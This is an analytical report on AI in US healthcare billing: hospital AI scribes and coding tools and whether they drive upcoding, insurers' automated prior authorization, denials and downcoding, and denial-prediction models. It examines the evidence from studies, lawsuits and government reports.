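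Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss. Whaley said others "clinically just don't really matter" and don't affect the patient's care, yet still raise the payment. A chart review could confirm that a patient had one of these conditions without settling whether the insurer should pay more for it.

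Many insurers share BCBSA's view. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of health plans surveyed by the consulting firm PwC named hospitals' and doctors' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising commercial costs. The survey measures what insurers believe, and they may be inferring AI's role from the same rising codes.

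### Coding was rising before generative AI

Hospitals were coding patients as sicker long before they had language models. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study in which stays with major complicating diagnoses became more common from 2012 to 2016 and payments rose, although patients were not more severely ill. They also cite federal auditors who found that Medicare billing shifted steadily towards higher severity from 2014 to 2019. Human coders working with older software produced both increases.

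Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding already added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, relative to earlier coding practices. That is about 22 times BCBSA's inpatient estimate from March, but the two estimates cover different groups of patients and use different methods.

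To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to show that coded severity rose faster than this older trend. BCBSA instead compared later years with a fixed baseline. If the share of complex admissions had already been rising by one percentage point a year and continued at that rate, BCBSA's method would count the two-point rise over two years as the result of new coding practices, even if no hospital had bought any AI.

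Trilliant's own study of outpatient visits has a similar problem. The company chose six large health systems that had announced AI scribes and used their claims from 2018 to 2024 to calculate the share of office and other outpatient visits billed at level 4 or 5.

| Health system | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
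| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

All six systems billed more high-level visits by 2024, but the comparison starts several years before ambient scribes became common. The study gives no adoption dates and has no comparison group of systems without scribes. In an earlier analysis, Trilliant found that level 4 visits by established patients across US physician offices rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. Much of the increase at the six systems might therefore have happened without scribes.

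The rules for visit levels also changed in 2021. Before then, doctors had to document a detailed history and physical examination to bill a high level. Now the level depends on medical decision-making or total time, so a doctor who makes a difficult decision after a brief examination can bill a higher level than before, with or without a scribe.

Trilliant partly avoids this problem by comparing 2021 with 2024, because the new rules were in force for the whole period. For established patients, the share of high-level visits rose from 63.1 to 72.6 percent for mental and behavioural disorders, but only from 33.1 to 35.0 percent for ear disease. AI scribes may have more effect on visits that are mostly conversation. But a rule that allows higher billing for longer visits could produce the same pattern if doctors took a few years to get used to it.

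Trilliant Health argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would require unrelated health systems or their software suppliers to conspire. That is a reasonable argument against organised fraud but not against upcoding, because several health systems could buy similar software with the same bias without anyone planning to overbill.

### Doctors with and without scribes

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), comes closer to isolating the effect of AI because the researchers knew which doctors got an AI scribe and when. It covers visits from January 2023 to April 2025. The analysis of individual visits included 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted one of two commercial scribes.

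The researchers compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among doctors without a scribe over the same weeks. A new billing rule or a general rise in coding would affect both groups, so its effect should largely cancel out. The two groups had also followed similar trends before adoption.

Adopters billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07). They also billed 1.81 more RVUs per week (0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits per week (0.05 to 1.56). The share of claims with a denial did not change. Holmgren and colleagues calculate that the weekly increase in RVUs is worth $3,044 per physician per year at 2025 Medicare rates.

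At those rates, 0.04 RVUs is worth about $1.30 per visit. A scribe may raise the bill for a particular visit by much more, as in Oakes's example of a $100 visit becoming a $130 one. But the bills for most visits can't have risen that much, or the average increase would have been larger.

Some of the weekly gain of 1.81 RVUs came from seeing more patients, but the study does not report how much. The full sample of 1.9 million visits works out at about 10 per physician per week. At that rate, an extra 0.04 RVUs per visit adds 0.4 a week, a little under a quarter of the gain. On this rough estimate, most of the extra revenue came from additional visits. If adopters saw 20 patients a week, the share from higher billing per visit would be closer to half.

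Some of the 0.04 could come from extra services rather than higher coding. But the researchers also adjusted for a score of each patient's other illnesses, based on the previous year's records, and this might hide part of the coding effect. If a scribe led doctors to record more illnesses, their patients would later appear sicker on this score, and the adjustment could attribute some of the increase in billing to illness.

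Doctors at UCSF chose whether to use the scribe, so those who planned to see more patients anyway may have been more likely to adopt it. The stable denial rate is weak evidence that the codes were correct, since insurers pay many claims without reading the notes. Holmgren and colleagues call for further research on whether the extra RVUs reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

The small effect at UCSF is consistent with BCBSA's much larger estimates. UCSF studied scribes in outpatient visits, where a higher billing level usually adds tens of dollars. BCBSA's inpatient estimates concern hospital stays, where a single diagnosis found by chart-scanning software can add thousands of dollars.

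### A larger effect in a second network

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) found a much larger effect in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, a working paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference. They studied 1,868 physicians at a six-hospital academic health network that introduced Abridge's scribe in stages, comparing those who had received access with those still waiting. Doctors did not know exactly when they would get access, so they had little chance to change their schedules beforehand.

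After getting access, physicians had five to six more appointments a month and billed about three more visits at level 4 or 5. Their output rose by about 35 work RVUs a month, which measure only the clinician's own work. The paper gives this as an increase of about 21 percent over the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15 percent of 226.8, so one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

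At UCSF the gain was equivalent to about 3.5 visits and 7.8 RVUs a month. The second network gained less than twice as many visits per physician but more than four times as many RVUs.

The extra appointments cannot easily explain such a large gain. Aslim and colleagues give a weight of 1.30 work RVUs for a level 3 visit by an established patient and 2.80 for a level 5 visit. Even if all six extra appointments were level 5 visits, they would add only 16.8 RVUs. Moving three existing visits from level 3 to level 5 would add another 4.5, for a total of 21.3.

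That leaves nearly 14 of the 35 RVUs unexplained. Some could come from procedures or from new patients, whose visits can carry higher weights. Doctors may also have coded some visits at level 5 instead of level 4, which would add RVUs without changing the combined number of level 4 and 5 visits. Separate figures for each level and for procedures would show how much each contributed.

Aslim and colleagues conclude that the shift to higher levels reflects the care doctors provided, not an increase in coding intensity. But they also suggest that doctors may now be billing correctly for visits they used to undercode, which would be a justified increase in coding intensity because the same visit would get a higher code. They do not report checking the billed levels against the notes or recordings, so they cannot rule out upcoding either.

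The researchers used Abridge's data on doctors' use of the scribe and thank the company for administrative support. This is a reason to want another team to repeat the analysis, though it does not make the results wrong. The July 2026 version is also unfinished, and the researchers promise a fuller analysis of the network's health records.

Vendors also report large gains. Ambience says its scribe raised coding complexity by 4 percent at John Muir Health in California. It also advertises an extra $13,000 per clinician per year, more than four times the UCSF figure. Companies tend to publicise results from their most successful customers. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation. A rise in revenue or complexity is not enough to confirm that claim.

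### How hospitals explain the increase

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the insurers' allegations unsubstantiated. It gives three other reasons for higher codes: patients are older and have more chronic disease, simpler care has moved out of hospitals, and coding rules have changed. It adds that hospitals have legal and contractual duties to code correctly and that people still need to check what AI produces. It accuses insurers of upcoding their own members.

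The association reports that the case-mix index, the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients, rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024, and cites this as evidence that patients are sicker. But the weight depends on the codes, so the index also rises when hospitals code more severe illness for the same kinds of patients, and it can't be used to tell whether illness or coding caused the increase.

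Moving simpler care out of hospitals could substantially raise the share of inpatient stays that are complex. If a hospital has 1,000 inpatient stays, 500 of them complex, and 100 of the simple cases become day surgery, it still has 500 complex stays but only 900 in total. The complex share rises from 50 to 55.6 percent, although patients are no sicker and the hospital hasn't changed how it codes. That rise is larger than the one at the 90 percent of hospitals outside BCBSA's fastest-growing group.

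This explanation is much weaker for childbirth, because most US births still take place in hospital. Mothers also could not have aged enough in three years to triple the rate of anaemia at some hospitals while it barely changed at others. The 2021 reform of coding rules could explain part of Trilliant's results, because it applied to office visits. But it did not affect inpatient DRGs, and a national rule would not by itself make one group of hospitals diverge from the rest.

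The American Hospital Association's explanations could plausibly account for a gradual national increase, but not for the sharp rises in particular diagnoses at particular hospitals. Those rises suggest that these hospitals changed how they documented or coded patients. The change could have come from AI or from a campaign by human documentation staff. The insurers' studies cannot show which, because they do not record who or what suggested each diagnosis.

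### Data that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts something different, and researchers could test most of these predictions with data that hospitals or insurers already have.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Patients became sicker | Test results and treatment change along with the codes |
| Simpler cases moved out of hospital | The complex share rises, but the number of complex stays per 1,000 insured people does not |
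| Coding rules changed | Codes change around the date of the new rule, at hospitals with and without AI |
| AI finds real diagnoses that hospitals used to miss | Codes rise after the tool starts, test results stay the same and chart reviewers confirm the new diagnoses |
| AI adds unsupported diagnoses | Codes rise after the tool starts, test results stay the same and chart reviewers reject many of the new diagnoses |

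Blue Cross insurers could check the second explanation now, because they know how many people they cover. They would only have to publish the number of complex stays and the number of simple stays per 1,000 members alongside the percentages.

To test the effect of AI, researchers also need to know which tool each hospital used and when it started. The federal survey of 2,203 hospitals asked about AI for billing codes in 2025, so researchers could start by linking its answers to claims. However, a hospital that buys coding software may hire more documentation staff in the same year, which could also raise its bills. A better test would be to switch the software on at different times in randomly chosen departments and compare those departments. Holmgren and colleagues also call for randomised studies of scribes.

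Laboratory results would help show whether patients had become sicker, because they do not depend on what anyone codes. For anaemia after childbirth, researchers could compare mothers' haemoglobin levels before and after a hospital installed the software. If haemoglobin stayed the same while coded anaemia tripled, the mothers had not become sicker. Independent reviewers could then read a sample of charts without knowing whether AI was in use. The sample would have to include mothers without the code, to show how many cases the hospital had missed.

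The trend over time would be less informative, because the increase could level off whether AI billing tools mainly recover missed diagnoses or upcode. Tim Noel, chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, said that the tools have raised the cost per visit or stay but that the effect "will get to saturation", according to Becker's *UnitedHealthcare CEO*. An increase that comes mainly from missed diagnoses should slow once few are left to find. One that comes from upcoding could also slow, because a second major complicating diagnosis adds nothing to most DRG payments.

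For office visits, reviewers would need the recording as well as the note, since a scribe can write down something nobody said. The network in the NBER paper keeps its recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, so researchers there would have to arrange the review in advance. By the time a rise in visit levels showed up in the claims, the network would probably have deleted the recordings.

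## Automated denials and payment cuts by insurers

Insurers use software to decide which treatments to approve and how much of each claim to pay. In 2024 an association of state insurance regulators surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states, and 84 percent used AI or machine learning, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 percent used it for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims. The survey is older than DataSpring's but probably covers about ten times as many insurers.

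### How an insurer processes a request and a claim

When Helen Marsh's request for a hip replacement arrives, the insurer's software first checks that the form is complete and estimates how difficult the case is. It sends simple requests for a quick decision and harder ones to a nurse or doctor.

The software then looks for the evidence that the plan's coverage criteria require, which in Helen's case is an X-ray report and a record of failed physiotherapy. If it finds both, it can approve the operation in seconds. If it finds only the X-ray report, it may ask for more records or send a reviewer a summary that recommends denial.

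Helen went home after her operation, but many patients her age first spend some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. Other software compares such a patient with past patients to estimate how many days they will need there. The insurer may use the estimate when deciding how long to keep paying.

After the hospital submits a claim, the insurer's software checks whether each procedure code is paired with a diagnosis the insurer accepts for it. The software can then batch mismatched claims for denial. Downcoding software compares the billed visit level with the diagnoses on the claim, or with what similar doctors bill, and lowers levels that look too high.

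The harm from a mistake depends on what the software may do without human review. A tool that can only approve requests will sometimes make the insurer pay for unneeded care, but it cannot refuse anyone. It could still harm patients indirectly if reviewers began to doubt any request it had not approved. When a tool recommends denial, the patient depends on a reviewer who has time to read the record and is free to disagree. When a tool cuts a payment and nobody reads the record, an error stands unless the hospital notices and objects. The patient has usually been treated by then, so the hospital bears the loss first.

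### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit over these tools concerns nH Predict, which belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also reviews requests for other insurers. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

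The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth let the tool override patients' doctors and knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate. It also alleges that the company counted on only about 0.2 percent of members appealing, as quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*.

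UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division said the tool is a guide for families and care providers and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

No court has decided who is right. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the families sue for breach of contract and bad faith. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make claim decisions, and the families argue that it broke this promise by using AI. A court could therefore rule for the families based on who made the decisions, without determining how often the tool's estimates were wrong.

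The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 9, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and how much UnitedHealth expected to save on care after hospital stays by buying naviHealth. The company must also produce pay, performance and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend how much care to cover. It does not have to release the tool's data, rules or source code, so outside experts may be unable to test its accuracy directly. The court postponed deciding whether UnitedHealth uses the tool to make coverage decisions.

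The families have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class action.

Some evidence suggests that naviHealth's staff had little freedom to depart from the estimates. Potter reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, staff would have had more room in individual cases.

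Two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) raised the same concern in a July letter to UnitedHealthcare. The subcommittee had earlier reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. All three said that people made every final denial, but the subcommittee documented ways staff may have felt pressure to follow the software. It also found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth.

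That timing fits the families' account, but naviHealth brought its own reviewers and procedures as well as an algorithm, and any of these could have raised the rate. UnitedHealth also denies a far larger share of requests for some types of care where it does not use nH Predict. In June 2024 it refused 71 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals and 66 percent for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, according to MedCity News (2026). For skilled nursing facilities, UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9 percent. The court accepted UnitedHealth's evidence that naviHealth does not use the tool for either type of hospital, so an insurer can evidently deny most requests for a service without it.

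### What successful appeals show

PHTI reports that patients or their doctors appeal 12 percent of Medicare Advantage denials and that 82 percent of those appeals succeed, so insurers reverse about 10 of every 100 denials. The success rate does not directly measure how many of the 88 that were not appealed were wrong.

The figures for 2024 are almost the same. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, 11.5 percent of the denials were appealed, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). About 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

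Very different error rates could produce these results. Suppose that, out of 100 denials, patients appealed 10 wrong ones and 2 correct ones, and won only the 10 appeals against wrong denials. Their success rate would be 83 percent whether 20 or 80 of the 100 denials were wrong.

Appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials. Doctors are more likely to help with an appeal when the medical record is strong, and hospitals put more staff time into appeals for expensive treatments. A strong record makes success more likely, so appealed denials are probably wrong more often than the rest. But some patients with strong cases never appeal because they are too ill, do not understand the denial letter or pay for the care themselves.

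A successful appeal does not prove that the first decision was careless, either. The hospital may have left out a document and supplied it later. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer may also reverse a denial to protect its plan's star rating, Medicare's published quality score. If the insurer upholds the denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the rating.

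| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 100 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9 |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation hospital, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13 |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13 |

The nursing-facility figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report on 19 insurers by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the denials its members appealed. Either insurers often wrongly refuse this care, or they back down when a patient appeals. In both cases, a patient who doesn't appeal loses care they would probably have got by appealing.

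The 90 percent error rate alleged in the Lokken lawsuit is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. If only 0.2 percent of patients appeal, 1,000 denials lead to 2 appeals. Even if both succeed, they don't show how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

Reviewers need a random sample to estimate the error rate among all denials. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. An estimated 13 percent of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules.

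Some insurers applied criteria that Medicare does not have, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said the documentation was insufficient when the records already in the file were enough.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). A 95 percent approval rate is compatible with 13 percent of denials being wrong. Out of 1,000 requests, insurers would deny 50, including 6 or 7 wrongly.

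Appeals correct only some of these errors. In 2018 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or about 6 percent. If 13 percent of that year's denials were wrong, appeals corrected fewer than half of them. The random sample is now seven years old and has no record of whether software played a part in each denial. No equivalent review of recent AI-assisted denials appears to exist.

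### Why a human reviewer may not catch the errors

In January 2026, *Health Affairs* published a broader analysis of AI in coverage review by Mello and colleagues, all at Stanford. It covers 21 tools, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). The researchers drew on existing studies, vendors' product descriptions and their own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford's hospitals.

They think AI could approve clearly allowable requests without delay, help hospitals send complete requests, and help patients and doctors challenge wrong denials. But they say evidence on how well the tools work is still scarce, so these possible benefits have not been measured.

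Their main worry is that human review could become a formality. The law requires many plans to have a medical professional review each denial. If software chooses which parts of the record the reviewer sees and adds a recommendation, the reviewer may start with an answer in mind. In Helen's case, a summary with the line "no physiotherapy documented" would look complete to a doctor who never opened the scanned letter from her physiotherapist. Insurance staff who handle claims often lack clinical training and work under severe time pressure, which makes such gaps harder to spot.

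Mello and colleagues also warn about tools trained on an insurer's past decisions. Suppose an insurer denied 100 nursing-facility stays and reversed 17 on appeal. Of the other 83 denials, 82 stood only because nobody appealed. A model trained on these outcomes would treat all 83 as correct and deny similar stays in future.

Hospitals' software can also encourage denials. If a hospital chooses which denials to appeal using a tool that predicts success based on the insurer's past decisions, an insurer that rejects every appeal for a certain treatment will soon receive fewer of them. This gives the insurer a reason to keep rejecting them.

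Another weakness is that medical records often omit whether a patient has someone at home to help. A model that estimates when a patient can leave a nursing facility may therefore give the same date for a woman whose daughter lives with her and a woman who lives alone.

Outsiders can rarely check how insurers use AI. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI, and many do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias. One large insurer has about 1,000 AI tools, which Mello and colleagues consider too many to oversee properly.

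They recommend that insurers formally attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess all remaining requests without an AI summary or an AI recommendation to deny them. This would save less time than current tools do, because difficult requests take reviewers the longest.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare has required prior authorization for only a few services, but on January 1, 2026 it began a trial of AI-assisted review called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial runs to the end of 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025). It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some orthopaedic pain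 treatments.

Parsons Behle's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse* lists one contractor for each of the six states: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. Doctors and suppliers can ask the contractor for approval beforehand. If they don't, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

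CMS pays the contractors a share of the spending they prevent. For each claim Medicare denies because of a contractor's review, CMS starts with the amount it would have paid, applies a discount and a payment rate, and adjusts the result for the contractor's accuracy and speed. For requests refused in advance, CMS uses average past payments in the region, according to the National Law Review.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that Medicare would have paid $10,000 for a wound product and the contractor's share is 10 percent. Under this formula, the contractor earns $1,000 for refusing the request and nothing for approving it. This creates a stronger incentive to deny than a flat fee per review would.

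The adjustment for accuracy offsets this incentive only if it is large enough. A contractor that correctly refuses 200 such requests earns $200,000. Wrongly refusing another 20 would bring in $20,000 more. To make the wrongful refusals unprofitable, CMS would have to find the errors and then cut the contractor's total pay by more than 9 percent.

Appeals alone would uncover few wrongful denials. In 2022, providers and patients appealed only 6.4 percent of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare, and 28.7 percent of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF. To find more, CMS would need to check a random sample of the contractors' denials.

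No figures on the accuracy of the contractors' decisions appear to be public yet. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* projects only a modest effect in the first year, because few patients use the services. Most of the spending is on skin substitutes, where rising prices have driven much of the growth. Prior authorization can reduce the number of products Medicare buys but does not lower their prices.

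The trial may also end early through repeal, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, though KFF described it as still under way in July 2026.

### Cigna's batch refusals and lower visit levels

Some insurers' software acts only after the patient has had the treatment. One example is Cigna's PxDx system (short for procedure and diagnosis). A lawsuit alleges that it let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second, which would leave no time to open a medical record. According to Potter, Cigna was still fighting the suit in September 2026.

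Software can match procedures with diagnoses using a list of accepted pairs, without advanced AI. Even a medically sound list can lead to wrong denials when coders leave a diagnosis off the claim. Suppose a patient with a bone disease needs a vitamin D test, but the claim lists only tiredness. The codes don't match, so the software denies the claim, even though the patient's record shows why the doctor ordered the test.

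Such errors also occurred when people did more of the work. The inspector general's 2019 sample included 250 refusals to pay for care patients had already received, and an estimated 18 percent of such refusals broke Medicare's rules or the insurer's own billing rules. Most of these errors happened because a person overlooked something or because someone programmed or updated the claims system incorrectly. A programming mistake is more dangerous than an oversight because the system repeats it on every similar claim.

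Cigna's October 2025 policy lowers many level 4 and 5 visits by one level, which reduces payments without refusing them entirely. Dai and colleagues report that Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews. According to PHTI, other insurers compare each doctor's visit levels with those of peers with similar patients, or pay less for certain billing modifiers, which are additions to a code that describe special circumstances.

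Dai and colleagues write that Cigna does not lower the billed code level if the documentation clearly supports it. The American Hospital Association (AHA) says such programmes often cut payments without anyone reviewing the documentation. Both accounts could be accurate if an insurer lowers the code first and reads the documentation only when the doctor objects.

Helen's clinic visit was level 4 partly because the surgeon had to decide on a major operation for a patient with heart failure. The claim lists her hip disease, diabetes and heart failure, but not the surgeon's reasoning. Downcoding software that uses only the claim could easily classify the visit as a routine discussion of a painful hip and reduce the payment to level 3.

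Insurers have not published how often these cuts are correct. PHTI reports that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after doctors objected and state regulators looked into them, but it doesn't name the insurers. The effect on total spending is also unknown.

### The insurers' case and the hospitals' reply

Insurers argue that someone has to limit unnecessary care. PHTI cites estimates that prior authorization reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. Lower spending does not show that the care avoided was unnecessary, but one Medicare programme provides better evidence. Medicare saved about $650 million over four years by requiring approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, according to KFF. CMS extended the programme nationwide after it met the conditions for expansion, which included maintaining patients' access to care. This result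 supports prior authorization for a service known to be overused, but it does not support automated denial in general.

Insurers also argue that they are responding to inflated codes. Insurers at PHTI's workshop said that coding intensity rose immediately when hospitals switched on AI tools. PHTI gives the example of a health system that recorded 5 percent more level 5 visits and 7 percent more level 4 visits by established patients after it adopted an AI scribe. The increase was worth $1,004 per clinician per month, about four times the gain at UCSF. These figures come from a KLAS Research report that the scribe's vendor, Suki, hosts on its website. As with the Blue Cross estimates, the increase alone does not show how many of the higher codes were wrong.

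The insurers' strongest argument for AI is speed. Some Medicare Advantage plans told the government that they now approve services with very clear criteria almost instantly, according to CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). In June 2025 more than 50 insurers pledged to answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. But an insurer can get nearly all of that speed from software that only approves requests, so faster approvals don't justify automated denials.

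Hospitals reply that downcoding reduces payment for care they have already provided and forces them into costly appeals, which they often win. As with patients' appeals, these wins don't show how often the insurers' decisions are wrong overall, because hospitals choose which cuts to contest.

AHA also accuses insurers of inconsistency, because some of those that lower hospitals' codes describe their own members as unusually sick when their payments depend on it. These insurers have a conflict of interest, but the two practices don't necessarily contradict each other. A risk score reflects a member's illnesses over a whole year, while a visit level reflects what happened at one appointment, so a member with heart failure can still have a simple visit about a rash.

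### Who loses most

Frail patients face some of the highest denial rates. Insurers and their contractors refused 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else, according to HHS OIG. Some of that gap may be justified, since a nursing home can provide part of the care itself. However, naviHealth's denial rate for these residents was nearly 50 percent higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers, according to the senators' letter, and nobody has explained the difference.

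A denial can harm patients even if they win the appeal. KFF reports that initial denials delayed post-hospital care by an average of five to six days. Many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. The hospital also loses money if the insurer pays a fixed DRG price, because it usually gets no extra payment for the added days.

Blanket downcoding would hit practices without AI hardest, as would the general rate cuts that Dai and colleagues expect. Suppose an insurer lowers one in five level 4 visits to level 3 at every practice, and each cut costs the practice $40. A large health system and a rural clinic each have 1,000 visits, and both used to bill 400 of them at level 4. The large system has since bought an AI scribe.

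| | Large system with an AI scribe | Rural clinic without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 visits before | 400 | 400 |
| Level 4 visits billed now | 500 | 400 |
| Level 4 visits paid after the insurer's cut | 400 | 320 |
| Change in income since before | $0 | −$3,200 |

The large system ends up with the same revenue as before, minus the price of the scribe. The rural clinic loses $3,200 although its coding never changed. PHTI notes that hospitals without AI tools are more often small, rural or independent. If the clinic had been undercoding, the cut would reduce payments that were already too low.

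An insurer could avoid much of this by looking only at practices whose visit levels had risen suddenly. Comparing doctors with their colleagues is less reliable. A rural doctor with unusually sick patients may bill more level 4 visits than others in the area and lose money for it. Doctors in a group who all use the same scribe will also look normal when compared with each other.

Small practices are also less able to win the money back. If an insurer cuts a payment by $40 and half of appeals succeed, each appeal recovers an average of $20. A clinic where an appeal takes half an hour of staff time at $40 an hour would only break even, while a health system whose software drafts the letter for $5 would gain an average of $15. The insurer's cuts would then last longest at small practices, which had done the least to cause them.

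## Claim correction, appeals and patient billing

Hospitals can appeal when an insurer's software denies or reduces a payment, but preventing the denial costs less, so many hospitals check claims with their own software before sending them.

### Checking a claim before it goes out

The simplest checking software, called a claim scrubber, applies fixed rules. Jadoon, Miakhil and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, describe one that stops a claim unless it has a procedure code, a charge above zero, at least one unit of service, a drug code and a service date before the claim date. They admit that two of these checks would reject valid claims. One is presumably the drug code check, since many visits involve no drug.

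Denial prediction models learn from past claims which new ones insurers are likely to refuse. Kim, Sridharan and colleagues (2020) trained an early model, *Deep Claim*, on 2.9 million claims from two US health systems. Jadoon and colleagues used 678,881 claim lines, each for a single service, that clinicians sent to one US insurer between 2017 and 2024. The insurer denied 31.9 percent of them. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the older lines and tested it on 139,615 newer ones.

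Staff reviewing the riskiest fifth of the test lines would have checked 27,923 lines. The insurer denied 23,189 of these, about half of all its denials, and paid the other 4,734, which would have been false alarms. Reviewing the riskiest 30 percent would have caught 30,565 denials but raised the number of false alarms to 11,319. A false alarm takes up some hospital staff time and delays the claim, but the patient has already had the care.

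Billed amounts predicted denials better than any other kind of information, but they can mislead the model. One practice submitted a $200 claim 276 days after the visit. The model estimated a 28 percent risk of denial because the charge was small, but the insurer denied the claim line for lateness. A simple rule about filing deadlines would have caught the problem. Hospice enrollment accounted for 8 percent of denials in the training data, and an ordinary insurance check can reveal it.

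The model did clearly worse on practices whose claims were not in its training data. Jadoon and colleagues also tested it only on past claims from clinicians, so their results don't show whether it would reduce denials or work on claims for hospital stays.

### What a model learns from past refusals

A denial-prediction model learns from the insurer's decisions, just as coding software tuned on accepted claims does. Jadoon and colleagues acknowledge that their model would reproduce any bias in those decisions.

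Suppose Helen Marsh's health plan often removes the diagnosis of acute heart failure from claims, even when the patient had it. The hospital's software flags her claim as risky, and staff can respond in several ways.

| Response | Is the claim correct? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the chest X-ray and drug chart | Yes | The plan has the evidence it needs to pay |
| Change the code to chronic heart failure | No, it leaves out the acute episode | No dispute, but the hospital is underpaid |
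| Add acute respiratory failure, which this plan rarely questions | Only if Helen met the criteria for it | Full payment, possibly through upcoding |

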